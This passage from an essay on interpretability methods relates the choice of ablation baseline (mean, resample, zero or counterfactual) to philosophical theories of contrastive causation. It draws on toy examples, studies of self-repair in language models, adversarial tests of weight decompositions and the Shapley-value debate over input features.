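The replacements are the same in both rows, but only the claim in the first row is well defined. If the researcher drew prompts completely at random, some would be about other football players and leave the answer unchanged, so neither row would be uniform.

In the toy example, suppose X is also 5 on some inputs. When X is 6, the possible replacements other than 6 are 4, which leaves Y2 at 1, and 5, which lowers Y2 to 0. The claim "X being 6 rather than one of the others caused Y2 to be 1 rather than 0" therefore fails Northcott's condition. If 4 and 5 are equally common, the average change in Y2 is −0.5, but neither replacement changes Y2 by that amount.

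One could instead treat the random draw as a single alternative with an uncertain result. Northcott suggests that if the alternatives led to their results only by chance, causation would presumably depend on the probabilities of those results. The average effect is then well defined, and most resample ablations report it. But it depends on the reference set as well as the network. If 4 became three times as common as 5, the average change in Y2 would be −0.25, although the network would be the same.

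McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's activations with those from 15 other prompts and found substantial differences between the replacements, which they treated as noise to average away. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but on a contrastive account each replacement is also a separate comparison. If some replacements raise the output while others lower it, collecting more draws will make the average more precise but won't make the individual effects agree. A plot of those effects would show the disagreement.

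### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Mean ablation uses the same reference set as resample ablation, but it averages before running the network instead of afterwards. For an input x, the two outputs are

mean: M(x; do(A = E[A(x′)])),

resample: E[M(x; do(A = A(x′)))].

The first compares the current activation with a single alternative, which the component may never produce. The second compares it with many activations the component does produce and averages the results.

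Hitchcock's trial also records how many patients survive without medical complications, and for this outcome the probability at the average dose can differ widely from the average probability. The probability is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.3 with a moderate dose and 0.1 with a strong dose, which has serious side effects. Suppose that half the patients in a reference group take a placebo and half take a strong dose, and that a moderate dose is exactly half a strong one. The average dose is then moderate, which gives a probability of 0.3, but the average probability in the group is only 0.15. A patient on a moderate dose is therefore as likely to survive without complications as someone on the average dose, but twice as likely as a patient chosen at random from the group.

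If the output is a straight-line function of the activation, both methods give the same answer on average. Otherwise the gap depends on how sharply the function bends and how much the activation varies. For a single activation with mean μ and variance σ², and an output f(a) that bends smoothly,

E[f(A(x′))] − f(μ) ≈ ½ f″(μ) σ²,

where f″ measures the bend. For Y2 in the toy example, f″ is 2 and σ² is 1, so the gap is 1. This is exactly the difference between resample ablation, which leaves Y2 at 1, and mean ablation, which lowers it to 0. For Y1, f″ is 0 and so is the gap.

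More draws don't close this gap, since they only make the average on the left more precise. Miller and colleagues found that a circuit scored lower under resample ablation than under mean ablation. This needn't mean that one method is faulty, because the network's output given the average activation may differ from its average output given the individual activations.

### One scale for every ablation

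Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on a single scale. They start with a pair of prompts, x and its partner x′, and a component whose activation is one number. Let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two prompts, and let Δ = A(x′) − A(x). If a researcher replaces the activation on x with v, the "dose" is

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

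The dose is +1 when the component keeps its own activation, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when it takes its partner's activation. Doses below −1 move the activation past the partner's, and doses above +1 exaggerate the original difference between the two.

In the toy example the midpoint is 5. When X is 6, its partner's value is 4 and Δ is −2, so replacing X with 0 gives a dose of 2 × 5/(−2) = −5. When X is 4, Δ is +2 and the same replacement gives a dose of +5.

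| X replaced by | Dose when X is 6 | Dose when X is 4 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mean) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the opposite value (counterfactual) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| a random draw (resample) | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | 1 |
| 0 (zero) | −5 | +5 | 25 |
| 4.29 (optimal for Y1 and Y2 together) | −0.71 | +0.71 | 0.5 |

Y2 always equals the dose squared, so the scale accounts for every result in the table. It also shows that zero ablation is quite different from removing the difference between the two kinds of input. The value 0 is on the same side of the midpoint as 4, but five times further away. On half the inputs, zero ablation moves X far past its partner's value, and on the rest it moves X even further from the midpoint.

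Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 on every input here because 4 and 6 are equally common. If three-quarters of the reference inputs had X = 6, the mean would be 5.5. Mean ablation would then give a dose of +0.5 when X is 6, removing only half of the difference, and −0.5 when X is 4.

In real data each pair of prompts also has its own midpoint, and a single mean can't match them all. Suppose a component's average is 5, but its activations on one pair are 5.5 and 6. Mean ablation gives a dose of +3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 under mean ablation, mostly because Δ can be very small. When resample ablation draws from a balanced set of prompts, doses tend to be near +1 or −1, depending on whether the replacement comes from a prompt of the same kind.

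### Does a network repair itself?

Ahmad and colleagues developed the scale to study self-repair, in which other components seem to compensate when one is ablated, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit do. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, but McGrath and colleagues later found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally reduced the answer's score reduced it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they made up for about 70% of the loss.

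McGrath and colleagues describe two simple mechanisms that could keep an output steady. In both, the output is x + f, where x is the activation the researcher ablates and f is a later component's response. Under "erasure", f is always −x. Under "self-repair", f is 0 when x has its normal value and equals that normal value otherwise. Suppose the normal value is 2.

| x | f under erasure | f under self-repair |
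|---|---|---|
| 2 (intact) | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 (ablated) | 0 | 2 |

Ablating x raises f by 2 under both erasure and self-repair, so the size of that response doesn't distinguish them. Setting x to 1 distinguishes them, because f then rises by 1 under erasure, in proportion to the change in x, but by the full 2 under self-repair. One contrast can't show the shape of the response, which is why Ahmad and colleagues tested several doses.

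They studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each prompt asked whether a statement was true or false, and its partner prompt changed only the attribute the statement asserted. In each model one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They set the core to different doses and measured how much various later directions supported the correct answer. For each direction, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner prompt and recorded how far the correct answer's lead fell.

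They found that a later direction's contribution followed a nearly straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

for doses between −1 and +1. Here "own" is the contribution when the core carries no difference between true and false, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The direction contributes −2 in the intact network, so it works against the correct answer. At the midpoint it contributes 1, and when the core takes its partner's value it contributes 4. After an ablation this direction would look like a backup that had stepped in, although its response to the core never changed.

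Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a direction's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the same kind of line, and all seven were counterweights.

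This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair on these tasks comes from a response that was there before the ablation. It is weaker evidence for Ahmad and colleagues' larger claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They selected directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other directions. Thirteen of the 81 didn't pass the test, and neither did three of the ten IOI heads. The tests at half doses show that the response is smooth between the fitted points, but the researchers acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. They also say their account would fail for any component that barely responds to the core in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation, and they don't rule out such components in other settings.

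The straight line is also unreliable for some common ablations. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1, so for a distant zero ablation, the formula for λ still gives the position but the line no longer predicts the effect. Some outputs don't respond in a straight line even between −1 and +1, such as Y2 in the toy example, which is the square of the dose.

The scale also depends on a contrast, because the partner prompt determines its midpoint and unit. If we pair an input where X is 6 with one where X is 5 instead of 4, the midpoint becomes 5.5 and Δ becomes −1, so replacing X with 0 gives a dose of −11 instead of −5. Ahmad and colleagues show that with more than two kinds of input, a single replacement can amount to different doses for different later components, because each may respond to a different contrast.

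## What fixes the contrast: the question, the network or neither?

If the size of a component's effect depends on the alternative activation it is compared with, something has to determine that alternative. Otherwise a researcher could try baselines until one gave the desired result. Some philosophers think the question under investigation determines the alternative, and others think the circumstances do. Woodward's work suggests relying less on any single alternative and looking for causal claims that hold across many.

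### Contrasts from the question

An engineer says the poor state of a road caused an accident. A detective says the drunk driver caused it and the road didn't. Schaffer thinks both can be right, because they are asking different questions. On this view, called causal contextualism, the same causal sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another. Invariantists hold that the sentence has the same truth value whoever says it, so the detective has at best said something false but useful.

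Schaffer's evidence is again that people treat such claims as false, not just irrelevant. The detective denies that the road caused the accident, but nobody would deny that the earth is round just because the remark was irrelevant.

On Schaffer's account, a causal claim answers the question "What happened, and why?" The possible answers to "What happened?" are the alternatives to the effect, and the possible answers to "Why?" are the alternatives to the cause. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism*, earlier theorists of knowledge had struggled to explain what makes an alternative relevant, and contrastivists about knowledge similarly answer that the question under discussion does.

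The same idea applies to ablation. The attention head from the earlier example adds 2 to the score of every name and 1 more to the score of "Mary". Suppose it writes nothing on text where no name is expected next.

| Question | Baseline | Output measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the network answer "Mary" rather than "John"? | a partner prompt with the two names swapped | "Mary" minus "John" | −2 |
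| Why does it answer with a name rather than "the"? | draws from text where no name is due | "Mary" minus "the" | −3 |
| How far would the correct name's lead fall if an engineer deleted the head? | zero | "Mary" minus "John" | −1 |

A question may still leave a choice of contrasts. Two prompts make "John" the right answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The first prompt also changes the position of the right answer, from the first name mentioned to the second. To choose between the prompts, the researcher has to decide whether the question is about the name alone or about the name and its position.

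Some questions supply no alternative. Schaffer imagines a king who has eaten soup and died, and people who wonder whether the two events are connected. They take both events for granted, so they aren't comparing either with anything. Schaffer admits that he has no full solution to such cases. Researchers often ask a question of the same kind, "Is this head involved in the task?", and they have to make it more specific before they can use it to choose a baseline.

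Contextualism doesn't make every baseline acceptable, because a researcher can ask one question and choose a baseline that answers another. Suppose a researcher asks whether a head carries the information that a name is due, and replaces the head's output with its mean over prompts that all call for a name. The lead of "Mary" over "the" falls by only 1, since the mean still adds 2 to every name. The measurement is correct, but the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the head does little to promote names. Conmy and colleagues made a mistake of this kind when they evaluated resample-ablation searches of the Tracr network against a zero-ablation circuit.

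Contextualism does not make the results subjective either. Bebb (2021) explains in *Demarcating Contextualism and Contrastivism* that on a contrastive account, an ordinary causal sentence is incomplete and the context supplies the missing alternatives. Once the alternatives are specified, the network's weights determine whether the completed claim is true. One can accept this without deciding whether causation itself involves alternatives, because contextualism is compatible with either view, as Céspedes and Baumann (2022) argue in *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*.

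### Contrasts from the circumstances

In *A Defense of Causal Invariantism*, Montminy and Russo (2015) agree that causes make a difference, but they deny that the conversational context determines which differences count. On their account, c causes e if both events happened and at least one relevant alteration of c would have led to something significantly different from e. The circumstances around c and e determine which alterations are relevant.

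Removing an event completely is always a relevant alteration, and so is any alteration between the actual event and its complete removal. If an assassin puts 10 mg of poison in someone's coffee, the relevant alterations include 9 mg, 8 mg and so on down to none. An alteration is also relevant if some norm calls for it, whether the norm is statistical, functional, social, moral or prudential. A gardener who breaks a contract to water some flowers is a cause of their wilting. The Queen of England didn't water them either, but she isn't a cause because no norm required her to water them.

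Their best argument against Schaffer uses another poisoning case. The assassin uses 5 mg, which is enough to kill, after considering 10 mg. Suppose the larger dose is the only alternative anyone is discussing. The victim would have died either way, so on Schaffer's view it should be true in this conversation that the 5 mg didn't cause the death, but nobody would say that. A contextualist could reply that listeners think of "no poison" whatever they have been discussing, but then the alternative doesn't come from the conversation.

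Montminy and Russo also think some of Schaffer's examples change the facts rather than the question. If the railway switch stood at "broken" and someone moved it to "local", the move saved the passengers. Pointing out that "express" would have saved them too doesn't make that false.

Even if they are right, their account doesn't provide a baseline for measuring the size of an effect. It requires only one relevant alteration to make a difference, so it determines only whether something is a cause. In the toy example, X is a cause of Y2 on this account, but the effect could be −1, 0 or +24. They also set aside cases in which any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the effect, which are the same cases that make single ablations hard to interpret.

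Their rule about complete removal is hard to apply to an activation. If removal means setting the activation to zero, the verdict can depend on how a programmer wrote the network, as the effect of zero ablation did in the toy example. Zeroing a neuron that is always at 8 might change the answer. In an equivalent network where the same neuron is always at 0, zeroing it would change nothing. No statistical norm would call for another value either, so the neuron would no longer count as a cause.

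The philosopher Julian Reiss, in a talk called *Contrastive Causation*, argues that contrasts explain little until we know which ones are admissible. Reiss had a full English breakfast and then gave a talk. If he had eaten poisoned porridge instead, he wouldn't have given it. So eating the English breakfast rather than the poisoned porridge caused him to give the talk, which is an absurd explanation. Networks have many such cases. Replacing almost any activation with a million will turn the output into nonsense, so the activation being 6 rather than a million "caused" the right answer.

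According to Reiss, whether a contrast is admissible may depend on the beliefs, desires and opportunities of the people in the situation, and on the presuppositions and norms of the person analysing it. In one legal case, a ship's owners sent it to sea without properly licensed officers, and it later collided with another vessel. To decide whether the owners caused the collision, a court compares what they did with lawful conduct, even if they didn't know the law. Reiss concludes that once we have described the context fully, mentioning the contrasts is redundant.

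Most of Reiss's list doesn't apply to an attention head, because it has no desires or legal obligations. What remains is whatever the researcher contributes and one fact about the situation, the range of values the head takes on real inputs. That range depends on which inputs we count as real.

### Could the training data settle it?

The training data is the most promising candidate for fixing the contrast, because which data the network was trained on is a fact about its history, not about the researcher's interests. Training adjusted the weights to work well on that data, so if a component has a function, it presumably acquired it there. Statistical and functional norms would then both pick out the same set of inputs.

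But a current language model usually trains first on a huge collection of text, then on example conversations, and then on tasks where it learns from the scores of its own attempts. Its users may give it something different again. The weights also change throughout training, so most of the activations that a component produced during training came from earlier versions of the network. A researcher would have to run the finished network on the old data and decide how much each stage should count. Outsiders can't do this for many models. OpenAI, for example, never released the full text on which it trained GPT-2, the model in the IOI studies.

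The complete training data wouldn't provide a neutral baseline either. Suppose a name comes next at 2% of positions in the training text. The average output of the head in the table above would then add only 0.04 to each name, compared with 2 on an IOI prompt. Replacing the head's output with that average lowers the lead of "Mary" over "the" by almost 3, while the average over IOI prompts lowers it by 1. Anyone who uses the training data is therefore asking what distinguishes this prompt from text in general, which is a reasonable question but not the one Wang and colleagues asked about IOI.

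Random draws from the training data would also mix alternatives that change the answer with alternatives that don't, so a claim about them as a group would fail the uniformity condition in *Causation and contrast classes*.

### Claims that hold across many contrasts

On Woodward's account, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y. A claim about what would happen if someone intervened is stricter. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Y is 3 only when X is 1.5, which is X's actual value. On Lewis's theory, it is true that Y would be 3 if X were between 1 and 3, because X is already in that range and the actual situation is more like itself than any other is. On an interventionist reading the claim is false, because most interventions that put X in that range don't make Y equal to 3.

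When researchers report that "ablating the component changes the output" without naming a baseline, the claim is true on the interventionist reading only if every replacement within some understood range changes the output. "The component is a cause of the output" requires only that one replacement does. In the toy example, when X is 6, only the second claim is true of Y2.

| Claim | Y1 = X | Y2 = (X − 5)² |
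|---|---|---|
| Some replacement for X changes the output | true | true |
| Every replacement for X changes the output | true | false: 4 leaves Y2 at 1 |
| One formula gives the output for every replacement | true | true |

The last row illustrates what Woodward calls invariance. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, explain that a generalisation is invariant to the extent that it still holds when someone intervenes on the cause variables it mentions, and stable to the extent that it still holds when other things change. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, likewise relates stability to background conditions.

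The formula for Y2 is perfectly invariant, yet the baselines still give −1, 0 and +24. Invariance is a property of the rule that predicts the result each baseline will give, and it doesn't require those results to agree. A researcher who knows the rule can work out the effect relative to any alternative. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted are invariant for doses between −1 and +1 but fail further out.

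A rule about how A affects Y is stable to the extent that it holds when activity elsewhere in the network changes. The rule is perfectly stable if Y = A + B, but not if Y = max(A, B).

Blanchard and colleagues point out that we can make a claim more stable either by making it broader or by stating the condition on which it depends. A gene that makes people take risks will cause bungee-jumping only in those who can afford it and live near somewhere that offers it, so the broader claim "the gene causes risk-taking" holds in many more circumstances. "High LDL cholesterol causes heart disease" states a condition. It tells us which cholesterol to worry about, though it doesn't hold in more circumstances than "high cholesterol causes heart disease". Blanchard and colleagues call this second virtue guidance.

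It is often more important for an ablation result to specify when a component matters than to cover more cases. "Head 5.5 helps with IOI" is an unstable claim, because this induction head matters on an ordinary IOI prompt but hardly at all when the rest of the network is processing three unrelated names. "Head 5.5 helps when the rest of the network is processing a repeated name" is a better claim, even though it covers no new cases.

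Stability doesn't remove the need for judgement. Almost every causal claim fails in some circumstances, so we can't require it to hold in all of them. Blanchard and colleagues describe Woodward as asking instead whether a claim holds in many circumstances, especially those we regard as important. We need to know what the claim is for to decide which circumstances are important.

### Ablating at every strength

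*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that comes close to testing a claim under every intervention in a range. The researchers split 24 weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into 38,912 simple pieces, of which about 10,000 played a noticeable part. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the incoming activations and writes the result along one direction.

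A second network estimates how important each piece is on each input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Bushnaq and colleagues then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the piece always keeps its full strength. If g is 0, it can have any strength from full to none. The estimates are right if the output stays nearly the same for every choice of r, in every combination across pieces. Since nobody can try them all, Bushnaq and colleagues use random strengths and also an adversary, a search procedure that looks for the most damaging combination. On average, the estimates mark 205 pieces as having some importance at each position in the text.

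The combinations matter because pieces can cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 5. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would miss the effect of these two.

Testing combinations also rules out trivial explanations. One could invent a separate set of weights for every input, each built to give the right output on that input alone, and for each input label the other sets unimportant. This explanation would pass if the researcher always removed all the other sets at once, but it fails when some of them stay, because they interfere.

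The decomposition did well under random strengths and poorly against a strong adversary. The original model's average next-token prediction loss was 2.71, and random strengths raised it only to 2.84. The adversary's results depend on how long it searches.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

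For comparison, guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. The longer searches therefore found combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose weakening makes the model perform worse than guessing evenly.

Passing such a test is much better evidence that a piece doesn't matter on an input than finding no effect from a single ablation, because the choice of baseline could explain that result. But the strength of the evidence depends on how thorough the search is. A decomposition that looks fairly sound after 20 search steps looks broken after 160.

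Bushnaq and colleagues say that working with parameters avoids having to choose a baseline for activations. The procedure doesn't require that choice explicitly, but choosing the range of strengths has the same effect. Reducing a piece's strength to 0 replaces its weighted sum with 0, which is a zero ablation of that sum, and intermediate strengths move the sum towards 0 in a straight line. In the toy example, when X is 4, scaling it this way can give any value from 0 to 4, but not 5 (the mean) or 6 (the value on the opposite kind of input).

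The test also doesn't show which alternative produced which result. When X is 6, random strengths give Y2 an average of 7 and the worst strength gives 25, compared with 1 in the intact network. A researcher can't tell from either figure that Y2 would still be 1 if X were 4. The test can also miss redundancy. If Y = max(A, B) and both are 1, marking A as important and B as unimportant passes the test, because Y stays at 1 whatever happens to B. Marking only B as important also passes. The test correctly prevents a researcher from dismissing both, but whichever one the method dismisses could have kept Y at 1 by itself.

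Requiring a perfect score would also be too strict. Suppose 100 inactive parts of a network each add a little noise to an output, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1, so that the noise cancels. An adversary that removes only the negative half leaves a total of +5, although none of these parts is doing anything useful. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same ablation strengths on a whole batch of inputs. They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform and which inputs they care about. So the limits of even a test designed to cover every contrast depend on its purpose.

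### An earlier dispute about input features

Researchers who explain predictions by removing input features have already debated much of this question. Many compute Shapley values by adding features to a prediction one at a time and averaging each feature's contribution over all possible orders. They can draw values for the features not yet added from the whole population, or only from cases that match the features already added.

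Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued from causal theory in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2020) that the first way is right. Suppose a model outputs the value of feature 1, and feature 2 always equals feature 1. Each is 0 or 1 equally often, and both are 1 on the current input, so the output to be explained is 0.5 above its average.

| Missing features drawn from | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 |
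|---|---|---|
| the whole population | 0.5 | 0 |
| matching cases | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Drawing from matching cases gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores. Janzing and colleagues explained this with Pearl's distinction between observing and intervening. Observing that feature 2 equals 1 is good evidence about feature 1, but setting feature 2 to 1 changes neither feature 1 nor the output. The theory behind SHAP, the most popular software for computing Shapley values, required drawing from matching cases, but the software often drew from the whole population as an approximation.

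Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. A loan applicant who wants to lower their risk score needs to know which features the model uses. A biologist who trains a model on gene activity wants to learn about the disease, and a gene may be worth studying even if the model ignores it in favour of another gene that varies with it, so the biologist has reason to use matching cases. Janzing and colleagues were still right about what the model's output depends on, but people also use the same method to ask about other things.

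Neither side had settled which population to use. Merrick and Taly addressed this in *The Explanation Game* (2020), using norm theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller describe how people judge events against the alternatives that come to mind. Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the applicant's debt, and an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, so by that comparison, debt lowers the score by 10 and income makes no difference. If successful applicants have an average income of 70 and an average debt of 5, then compared with them, income lowers the score by 30 and debt still lowers it by 10. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing the comparison group to fit the question and reporting how the explanation varies within the group as well as its average.

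The dispute has not produced a single accepted baseline. Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee reviewed 24 algorithms in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2023). They treated how to remove features and how to compute the values as separate choices, and set out the trade-offs between the options.

The case for drawing from the whole population also applies to ablation, where it favours replacements that don't depend on the rest of the current run. Matching replacements to the rest of the run would be especially misleading for single neurons, because a neuron's value is usually predictable from the other neurons in its layer. A matched draw would put back almost the same value, and nearly every neuron would seem unimportant. Matching does keep the network in states that it ordinarily produces, and it suits a researcher who wants to know what information an activation carries,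 whether or not the network uses it.
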